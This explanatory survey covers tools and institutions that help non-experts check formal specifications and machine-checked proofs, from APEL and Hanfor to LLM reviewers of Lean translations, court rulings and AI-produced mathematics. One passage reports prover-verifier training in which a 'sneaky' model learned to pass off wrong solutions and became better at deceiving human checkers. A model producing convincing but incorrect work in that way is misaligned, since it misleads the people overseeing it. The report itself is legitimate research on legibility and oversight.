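An official who can't read R ∧ (O ∨ D) may still know what should happen when a disabled newcomer applies for the benefit. Several kinds of tool try to use this knowledge by showing the reader a worked case, a sentence in restricted English, a summary or another model's verdict, and asking a question the reader can answer without learning the formal language. With all of these tools, the reader can't catch a mistake that doesn't change what they are shown.

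### Choosing the right result

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system for people who don't know SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A language model translates an English question into several candidate queries. The reader sees the question, a tiny invented database and up to six possible results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".

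One of their questions asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns every name that appears on both lists. If Alice Smith has a cat and Alice Jones has a dog, the query returns "Alice" although neither has both pets. Even an expert would find this mistake hard to see in the SQL, but anyone who looks at a database containing the two Alices can see that the result is wrong.

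The difficult part is finding a database like that. APEL first collects many translations from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It groups the queries that give identical results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 most common groups. The more often Codex produced a group, the higher its starting probability. APEL then generates large random databases and calculates how much the reader's answer about each one should reduce the uncertainty:

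expected gain = H(before) − average H(after)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If every candidate returns the same result for a database, the expected gain is zero, because the answer can't be used to distinguish between them. APEL takes the database with the largest gain and repeatedly deletes 5% of its records at random, keeping as much of the gain as it can, until the database is small enough to read. The databases in the study had about eight records on average.

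When the reader picks a result, APEL raises the probability of the candidates that produce it but doesn't rule out the others, because readers make mistakes. It initially models a reader as knowing the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picking at random.

For the benefit rule, this search would lead to a disabled applicant with less than five years' residence, since the two formulas disagree only on such applicants. Suppose the formulas are initially equally likely and the official can answer only "refuse" or "grant". Under APEL's assumption, the official is right 85% of the time (70% plus half of the remaining 30%), so one answer raises the probability of the formula it supports from 50% to 85%. If a second official agrees, the probability rises to 97%. This assumes that the two officials' errors are independent, so 97% is too high if they learned the same wrong version of the rule.

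Zhong and colleagues tested APEL with 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. The 240 questions came from Spider, a public dataset for which database experts had written the queries.

| Difficulty of question | Codex's top choice correct | Students using APEL correct | Original experts correct | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
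| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Overall, the students did as well as the experts. The comparison slightly favours the students, because the experts had no candidates to choose from and had preferred short queries that the models of the time could learn. Two of the researchers also used APEL to correct the answer key, so the key may still contain mistakes that APEL can't reveal.

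For 12% of the questions, none of the candidates was correct, so choosing between them could not produce the right query. In the benefit office, suppose every candidate formula admits applicants who are exactly 65, although the rule covers only people over 65. A case about a 65-year-old would expose the mistake, but the search looks for cases where the candidates give different results, and here they all give the same one.

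Some questions also had no clear answer. One asked how many friends Kyle has, but there could be two students called Kyle. The participants spent time guessing what the question meant, whereas an official with authority over a rule could decide what it means.

### Approving tests

A similar method works for ordinary programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system Lahiri worked on at Microsoft Research. TiCoder compares several AI-written programs for the same request, finds inputs on which they differ, and turns these into tests for the user to approve or reject. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. Rejecting this test rules out every program that keeps repeats.

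In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The developers could also read code, so the results don't show how well a lay reader would do, even if the tests are easy to understand.

Tests can also check a postcondition before anyone has written the program. Lahiri's method requires the postcondition to accept the right output for each test and to reject altered outputs. Both of the postconditions for `common` that Kaufman and Murali showed to programmers would fail. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1]. The incorrect postcondition rejects [1]. The one that counted as correct accepts [1], but it also accepts an empty list, so it fails when the computer alters the output by deleting the 1. The person only has to confirm that [1]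 is the right output.

Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled a specification for the same problem "strong", although it too allowed an empty list. Automated tests of this kind exposed the omission and other labelling mistakes that the experts had missed. But the method depends on having the right tests, and the two examples in the documentation for `common` would not have exposed the incorrect postcondition.

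### English with fixed meanings

Engineers can also write requirements in sentences that people and computers can both read. In the Hanfor pattern language, an engineer fills in a template such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". Each template has a fixed meaning in formal logic.

A computer always applies that meaning, but a reader may not. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. Each participant saw 17 requirements with four diagrams each. Each diagram showed when R and S were true over a few seconds, and the participant had to say whether this behaviour met the requirement. The 26 people with no training in Hanfor got 75% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 10 with some training got 79%, which was not significantly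 different from the untrained group's score.

The averages conceal large differences between phrases.

| Wording | What the reader had to decide | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "R holds" | Does R ever stop holding? | 99% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | May S hold without R? | 64% |
| "R holds after at most …" | Must R then hold permanently? | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most …" | May S hold at the same moment as R? | 47% |
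| "once R becomes satisfied …" | Does it count if R is true from the start? | 11–17% |

A score of 11% on a yes-or-no question can't come from guessing. Nearly everyone understood the phrase the same way, and that meaning differed from the formal definition. A second reader or a majority vote would only have confirmed the mistake.

The designers had introduced one of these problems themselves. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R must stay true from then on, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to be true briefly. Henkel and colleagues noticed the inconsistency while preparing the study and left it in to see its effect. About 90% of participants understood the second sentence, and 53% understood the first. The researchers now propose adding words like "persistently" and "immediately" to the templates. Restricted English has an advantage here, because correcting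 one template clarifies every requirement that uses it.

Participants who knew more formal logic did much better (a correlation of 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering made no significant difference. So the English wording did not remove the advantage of formal training. But the study deliberately focused on awkward cases, and participants did well on the templates that companies use most often.

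Some designers have tried to organise formal languages the way lawyers organise rules. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for statutes, which often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere. Most programming languages require the programmer to combine these into one set of nested conditions. In Catala, the code for each exception can stay separate, directly below the paragraph of law it implements, so a lawyer can compare a few lines of code with the text above them.

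A programmer writing the benefit rule in Catala might have to make disability either an exception to the residence requirement or an alternative to the age requirement. This is the same choice as between the two formulas, but in a lawyer's terms. Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to implement France's family benefit rules and found a bug in the official implementation. That is good evidence that lawyers and programmers can find mistakes by working through a law together, but it doesn't measure how many a lawyer would find alone. Comparing one paragraph at a time may also miss mistakes in how exceptions far apart in the law combine.

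### From formulas back to plain language

A language model can describe an existing formula in English. For *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) taught students linear temporal logic and had them interpret formulas with and without such descriptions. The researchers then used what they learned in the classroom to improve their instructions to the model.

With a good description, readers could skip the formula and just decide whether the rule is the one they want. But an accurate word-for-word description may not be enough. If the model described x U y as "x until y", readers could still make the common mistake of thinking that y never has to happen. Even a more precise description may not help much, since exact comments didn't significantly improve programmers' judgement in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

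A description can be more useful when it explains a specific problem that a machine has already found. Engineers at Bosch can use a model checker, a program that tests whether a model of a system obeys a formal rule. If the model breaks the rule, the program produces a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in a violation. The raw output is a long formula followed by lists of variables. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tested software that explains this output in restricted English. The explanation lists the conflicting requirements and the components they belong to, marks the state where the error occurs, and gives the value that a variable should have had.

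Thirteen engineers first worked with raw output for a simple airbag system, in which the researchers had highlighted the conflicting requirements. They then worked with an explained counterexample for a more complicated power steering system.

| Task | Correct with raw output (of 13) | Correct with explanation (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Name both conflicting components | 8 | 10 |
| Name all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
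| Give the reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Suggest a suitable fix | 4 | 9 |

The first two rows aren't very informative, because the explanation states the answers. Giving the reason and suggesting a fix required more understanding, and the engineers did much better on both with the explanation, even though the system was harder. But everyone saw the raw output first and there was no control group, so practice may account for part of the improvement. All 13 engineers had some experience with formal methods, although three called themselves novices.

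The explanation can only describe a conflict between formal requirements. If the requirement for the whole system and the requirements for its parts share a misunderstanding, they may be consistent with each other, and there will be no conflict to explain. A safety engineer similarly said, in the survey that accompanied the experiment, that there is no benefit in making a flawed specification consistent.

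Amazon's commercial version of this approach, Automated Reasoning checks, lets companies check a chatbot's answers against their policies. According to Amazon's documentation, a company uploads a document, such as its parental leave policy, and the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables with descriptions in English. Staff review these and test them on sample questions and answers. The service can also generate scenarios from the rules for staff to judge as possible or not. Once the rules are in use, the service translates a chatbot's answer into the same variables and determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or is consistent with them but doesn't follow from them.

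The documentation explains how this works but is not evidence of how well staff do the review. The generated scenarios seem the most promising part, because a reviewer who saw a disabled newcomer being refused might object. An omitted rule would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to go back to the policy document and notice that a paragraph has no counterpart in the list.

### Making the trace easier to follow

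Some researchers keep the whole trace but change how it is displayed. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one language model to divide another's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the answer. The reader sees a coloured block with a one-sentence summary for each phase, and can click through to the original text. The traces were in ordinary language, but the same display could organise a long program or proof.

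Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as plain text and two in different ReTrace displays. With the displays, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy (median score 1.5 out of 2, versus 1 for plain text) and found the work easier. Seventeen of the 18 preferred a display to plain text.

However, the displays did not help them judge whether the model's answer was correct. They were right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, and in 17 and 16 with the two displays. The questions were too easy to reveal an improvement. In one, Natalia sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to say whether the model's total is right, which anyone can do without the trace. On a harder problem, the summaries might hide a mistake. The summary "calculates the total" is accurate whether or not the total is right, and a reader who finds it clear may not click any further.

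Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge the solutions. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

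After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, so the training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

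These solutions were in prose. Lean's kernel already rejects faulty steps, so the equivalent of a sneaky solution in Lean would be a theorem that looks like the intended one but differs from it. Training against such theorems might teach a model to avoid unnecessary local definitions and to write statements that are easier to compare with the original question.

### Machine reviewers

If few people can read a formal statement, developers can have another model compare it with the original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how well this works on 227 theorems and other statements from university textbooks. AI systems translated each statement into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

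In one test, three people independently judged 59 translations by Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics. The automatic verdict matched the majority of the reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%), but Lean had already rejected six of the translations. Of the other 53, the reviewers considered 47 faithful and six unfaithful. The two models caught four of the six and raised three false alarms, so they matched the majority 48 times, compared with 47 for simply accepting everything that Lean accepted.

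Six errors are too few to measure a catch rate. The models did better on a larger set of translations by a GPT-5.2 agent that had access to Lean's error messages. Three people reviewed all 67 well-formed translations that the models had rejected, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. An expert checked a sample of 70 that the models had accepted and found three wrong. If the sample is typical, the models caught about 90% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of about 9%. The programmers who judged postconditions did far worse, though the tasks were different.

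The agent's translations needed this review because Lean accepted 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% passed the full test. Access to Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness test. A model that keeps editing until Lean reports no errors can easily remove part of the theorem.

One of the mistakes shows how much a reviewer may need to know. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks identical, but Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all the conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three human reviewers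 gave it 10, 5 and 2.

Adding more models may not help much. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most of these were presumably faithful, so the overlap doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues warn against treating agreement between the models as independent confirmation.

A reviewer can also be less capable than the models it reviews. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 well-formed translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In a closer review, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only four of these as translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but in nine cases the evidence doesn't depend on its opinion, because GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

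As translations improve, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections will be false alarms even if its error rates stay the same, as happened with the imaginary careful reader. If it misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. Separating the few real errors from the false alarms again requires either a person who can read Lean or another model.

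Some developers prefer human reviewers to models. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translated 479 pages of mathematics into Lean. They had an expert compare each theorem they evaluated with its source, and used models only to help sort the statements, because a reviewing model may share the writing model's blind spots. They also report that GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models missed a faulty statement in a standard benchmark, which was discovered only when their system tried to prove it.

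Their expert audit passed all 875 statements. Textbook theorems are relatively easy to state in Lean, so all 875 may be correct. But in the AnnalsChallenge project, AI reviewers found mistakes in 11 of 50 formalisations that a team of experts had already checked. An audit that rejects nothing is hard to evaluate unless errors were planted for it to find. AI review and attempts to prove the statements each exposed mistakes that another kind of check had missed, which is a reason to use both alongside expert reading.

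### Comparing a paper with its Lean version

For a whole research paper, the reader also needs to know which results the Lean files cover. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, which searches the files for possible counterparts to each definition and theorem in a paper. A language model then classifies each counterpart as equivalent, weaker or otherwise different, or not a match. Separately, an ordinary program checks the proof for gaps, including gaps in the results it depends on. The model isn't given the result of that check, so it can misclassify what a theorem means but can't make an unfinished proof count as complete.

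The reader sees each item's status and the evidence for it. One theorem in a paper on arithmetic progressions is marked "partial" because the paper requires a single constant for all cases, whereas the Lean version lets the constant vary between cases. This problem is easy to miss when reading the two versions side by side. Hales's statement of the Kepler conjecture had the same problem.

Two annotators who knew Lean agreed on the correct status of 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail matched them on 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. When Gemini labelled a result fully formalised, it was wrong about 18% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never applied that label wrongly, but it missed about half of the seven results that were fully formalised. With so few of these results, the percentages are rough. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer for an auditor because they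 lead to unnecessary checking rather than misplaced trust.

In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) goes further and tries to let researchers formalise their own papers without knowing Lean. His review dashboard puts the paper's statement next to the Lean version. It also shows a translation of the Lean back into mathematical notation, made by a model that hasn't seen the paper, and another model's verdict on whether the two match. The researcher, who should be the best judge of what the theorem was meant to say, then records a decision.

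By July 2026, Garg had used AI agents to formalise 20 papers in full, 14 of them his own, and the whole library contained nearly a million lines of Lean. People had hardly used the dashboard. The models' verdicts all came from the same agent system that had written the Lean, so the verdicts and the Lean could contain the same mistakes.

The dashboard also can't show whether the definitions behind a statement are correct. One of Garg's theorems states that a certain quantity is convex, and the Lean version uses a definition of convexity from his library. The two statements match only if that definition is correct, and no person has checked most of the library. The faulty definition of prime numbers caused the same problem.

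Another example from Garg's own work is a Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. He writes that people unfamiliar with Lean, including himself, can't easily tell whether the definition is correct. He expects most users of his system to rely on the models' verdicts.

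## Who is entitled to check, and who is available

Researchers who rely on a model's verdict about a Lean definition have chosen to do so, but voters and credit applicants usually have no say in how a computer handles their votes or applications. Two European courts have ruled on what these people must be able to understand or check.

### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its method, and the agency replied that the method was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had told CK too little. The agency had said that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and it had sent her a score indicating very good credit,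 which didn't fit the refusal.

A Vienna court that later had to enforce this decision appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list contained:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

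With this list, a specialist could recompute the score, but most customers could not. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency, however complicated its method, has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, the Court held, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

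This kind of explanation can work well. Suppose the benefits office uses R ∧ (O ∨ D) and tells the disabled newcomer, "With five years' residence, you would have qualified." The newcomer can reply that the residence condition was meant only for people over 65. The office then has to deal with the ambiguity, even though the newcomer has never seen the formula.

But the applicant can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. The words "actually applied" require it to be faithful, and the expert's longer list would have let someone check. CK had good reason to want a check, since the score she received contradicted the decision. The Court said the agency must explain that contradiction too.

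If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled it incompatible with EU law. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should independently verify that the company's information is accurate. The ruling doesn't spell out a duty for the authority to recompute anything. An authority that wanted to do so would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did.

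A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, says that showing how changes in the data would affect a decision is a good way to explain it. It also says the ruling could help define the EU AI Act's separate right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk AI systems.

### Checking without special knowledge

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) set a stricter standard for elections. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines, according to the Library of Congress's summary, *Germany* (2009). The machines stored votes only electronically and printed the totals. A voter could see that the machine had registered a vote, but not whether it had recorded the voter's choice correctly.

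The Court ruled that people must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Its main reason was that elections in a republic belong to all citizens, so monitoring them is a task for citizens too. It also noted that one software error can affect every machine running it, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

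The government had relied on official tests of sample machines, secure storage and criminal penalties. The Court held that these can't make up for the citizen's inability to check. It said that publishing the source code wouldn't help much either, because only specialists can evaluate it. It allowed machines that also produce a paper record, which voters inspect before casting their votes and officials can count afterwards.

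Paper records let people check the result without understanding the software, and the same idea is useful for other formal traces. The benefits office could have staff decide a random sample of cases by hand, from the text of the rule, and compare their decisions with the computer's. This would reveal the ambiguity if the sample included a disabled newcomer and the staff read the rule differently from the programmer.

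The Interior Ministry had argued that requiring anyone to be able to verify everything, including the technical details and the approval of the machines, would overstretch the principle. The judgment partly avoids this problem because it covers only the essential steps. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that had itself criticised the machines, raised a more practical objection. It welcomed the end of what it called a "culture of expertism", but said the requirements were a de facto ban because the machines no longer save money once a single voter asks for a recount of the paper ballots. The Court left the 2005 result in place.

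Few formal traces have to meet the German standard. Nobody expects every citizen to be able to check a proof about von Neumann algebras, and the EU ruling leaves the formula itself to officials. Lay readers usually have to rely on someone else to check the trace.

### Relying on experts nobody chose

In 2019, experts caught a serious error in a Swiss internet voting system on behalf of people who had never heard of them. Swiss Post had proposed the system, called sVote and made by Scytl, for use by up to 100% of voters in the cantons that wanted it. To keep votes secret, a series of servers shuffles and re-encrypts the votes before anyone opens them. Each server has to produce a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the votes it passed on are the same ones it received.

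Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) that a server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. The flaw was in the commitments, which a server uses to fix a value now and reveal it later. In the simplest version, the server commits to a value a by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = Hʳ × Gᵃ

where H and G are public. When the server later reveals a and r, anyone can recompute C and confirm that the server hasn't changed its mind. This fails if the server knows a secret number e, called a trapdoor, such that G equals H raised to the power e. C is then H raised to the power r + ea, so any a and r that give the same total will pass. With e = 3, r = 10 and a = 4, the total is 22. The server can later pretend that it had committed to a = 6 with r = 4, because 4 + 3 × 6 is also 22.

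For numbers as large as those in sVote, nobody knows a practical way to work out e from G and H. But Scytl's code created each public number by choosing a random exponent and raising a fixed number to that power. The server could therefore calculate e from the exponents, so the system was safe only if the server erased them.

Scytl also had a formal proof that the system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error. But the proof assumed that the shuffle proofs were reliable and didn't model how the code generated the public numbers. Someone who checked every step would have approved it, just as they would have approved either derivation of the benefit decision. Lewis and colleagues conclude that formal proofs clarify what a system depends on but can't replace open public scrutiny.

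In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues credit a Swiss regulation with making the discovery possible. It required the source code to be free and easy to obtain online, and entitled anyone to study it and publish the results. Swiss Post, however, made the code available under an agreement that restricted when researchers could publish vulnerabilities. In slides, Lewis (2019) says the team decided not to sign any such agreement and contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. The team worked from an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine.

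Two other cryptographers, Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Switzerland, found the same flaw independently. Lewis and colleagues also published examples of false proofs that passed the check, so other people could confirm the flaw themselves. Because of this flaw and others that Haines and colleagues describe, no version of sVote ran in the Swiss referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October.

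Neither voters nor Swiss Post had chosen these experts, and their not being picked by Swiss Post was probably an advantage. The arrangement still depended on a few qualified people deciding to examine the code. One of the weaknesses also existed in an earlier version of sVote, which cantons had already used in binding elections. Many other countries use the same supplier without publishing the code, so outsiders are much less likely to find similar flaws there.

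The system did include a check for ordinary voters. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer, and after voting compared the code on their screen with the one on the sheet. Anyone can do this, but Haines and colleagues showed that malicious software on the voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the expected code. The voter would do the check correctly and be wrongly reassured. A paper ballot avoids this problem because the voter looks at the vote itself. An easy check can be worthless if its connection to the result depends on something only specialists can examine.

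### More claims than reviewers

Mathematicians rely on experts too. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes claims checked in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. He says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He was responding to a release too large for anyone to study all of it this way.

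On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematics problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports on his blog Xena that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third had formal proofs. These counts probably differ because some of the code covers only part of a paper.

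Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the Lean file covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise, but someone who saw a Lean file next to the paper might assume that the kernel had checked the main result.

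Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't systematically done this check or the other necessary ones, though he had no reason to think any would fail. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

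*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* explains the backlog with a simple calculation. Let H be the number of hours that qualified people in a field can spend on audits in a given period, and let a be the number of hours that one audit takes. They can complete at most

H / a

audits in that period. If producing one machine-checked claim costs g, an AI company can produce at most its budget divided by g. Kallel and El Louadi argue that g is heading towards zero while H and a hardly change, so the share of claims that anyone has audited will keep falling.

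Producing claims has become cheaper and faster. OpenAI estimated that finding its ten August results would take about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Leech and colleagues estimated that each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. In August, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic announced that its agents could do it in 30 hours.

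Nobody has measured how long it takes to audit these statements, so any estimate of the backlog depends on assumptions. Suppose 30 people can read both the mathematics and the Lean, each spends four hours a week on audits, and they want to check each of the roughly 325 manuscripts with Lean code (45% of 722) once.

| Hours per audit | Total hours | Audits per week | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
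| 2 | 650 | 60 | about 5 weeks |
| 8 | 2,600 | 15 | about 22 weeks |
| 40 | 13,000 | 3 | about 2 years |

OpenAI's August and October releases were about nine weeks apart. If a company published another 325 formalised manuscripts every nine weeks, reviewers who needed eight hours for each would complete 135 in that time and fall another 190 behind. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes any reviewer can audit any manuscript, when someone who can audit a statement in number theory may be unable to audit one about von Neumann algebras.

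Kallel and El Louadi also point out that a referee who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would often notice if the theorem's statement was odd. Once the kernel has checked the proof, nobody has to read it, so checking the statement becomes a separate job. That job is also less rewarding, since the reviewer no longer learns a new technique from the proof.

### How fixed is the time for an audit?

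The weakest assumption in this argument is that nothing reduces *a*. Some statements take very little time to audit. One of the October results is a theorem that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues report that the theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

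Buzzard describes the other extreme. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom Math has produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

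Much of this work needs doing only once. If a definition takes ten hours to check and 50 later theorems use it, the checking takes 12 minutes per theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue for shared libraries of reusable work like this. They worry that companies will instead produce huge amounts of code that nobody uses again. Their example is a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres. The company Math, Inc. used AI to finish the formalisation before the project's original team, but the team found it easier to discard the AI's code and write their own, still with AI help, than to clean it up.

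For theorems that are easy to state, machine checking greatly reduces the need for experts. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems, and his repaired version ran to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a machine-checked version existed by 10 November 2026. Anyone who knows some Lean can compare a one-sentence theorem with its formal statement in a few minutes, whereas checking the original proof would have taken a specialist months.

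AI reviewers, which caught mistakes that the AnnalsChallenge experts had missed, may also reduce the hours that people need to spend checking. The number of hours available could grow too. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who uses AI to formalise his own papers, has published instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. If others did so, there would be more formal statements to check, but each would have an auditor who knew what the theorem was supposed to say.

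The capacity argument is strongest for theorems that need many new definitions in fields with few specialists, such as the disputed result on Connes's conjecture. It is much weaker for theorems that use only familiar definitions.

### Naming a reviewer and labelling claims

One of the three remedies Kallel and El Louadi propose is for AI companies to disclose more about how they produce results. With each release, a company should report how many problems it tried and abandoned, how it chose them, how much it spent (including on failures), who reviewed the formal statements and what qualified them to do so, and which definitions don't come from a vetted library. OpenAI didn't report how many problems it had tried in its August release. It did in October, giving a figure of about 4,000, but Leech and colleagues note that it included the prompts it had used for only ten of the proofs.

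The list of new definitions would probably help auditors most, because it shows where to spend their time. A program can extract it, so a company has little reason not to provide it.

Kallel and El Louadi also want someone whose job is to read a formal statement and certify that it means the same thing as the original question. Journals would name this reviewer, separately from the referees, and institutions would pay for the work where they could. Payment could increase H directly. Other people would also know whom to question, which is hard when a company lists only itself as author, as OpenAI did in October.

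The last proposal is to label each claim with one of four levels of assurance:

1. The kernel has checked the proof.
2. The kernel has checked the proof, and the statements are in separate files for others to audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. A named expert has audited the statement, and someone has published an argument that it matches the original question.

They place OpenAI's August release at the second level. They in effect place the May disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which has a published human-checked version, at the fourth.

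Labels would show readers which claims nobody has audited, though they wouldn't add reviewers. They could also make readers too confident, because the third level requires only one expert, and a whole team of experts missed the AnnalsChallenge mistakes. Labels would be better if they recorded what kinds of check a statement has had, including AI review, rather than suggesting that one expert's approval is enough.

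### What strangers can contribute

Formal proofs, however, can reduce the need to trust the author. A mathematician who receives a 200-page prose proof from a stranger has to decide whether it is worth weeks of reading, and will usually judge by the sender's reputation. If the stranger sends a Lean proof of a statement that people have already vetted, a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, emphasises that users can export proofs and check them independently. In slides on Lean, he gives the example of a proof by two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, that resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. ChatGPT wrote their Lean proof, which people could accept without trusting ChatGPT.

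Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project is a large-scale example of this. Its aim was to determine which of several thousand simple laws about a single operation imply which others, which meant settling millions of separate questions. For example, x∘y = y∘x doesn't imply (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z), and taking the average of two numbers is a counterexample. The order of the two numbers makes no difference, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. A contributor can submit a counterexample like this without anyone knowing who they are, because Lean checks it. According to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, the project finished in December 2025.

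Tao expects more of what he calls "big mathematics", in which large, decentralised groups of people and machines divide up a problem. People would do the creative parts, and AI would do most of the technical work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a magazine account of this view.

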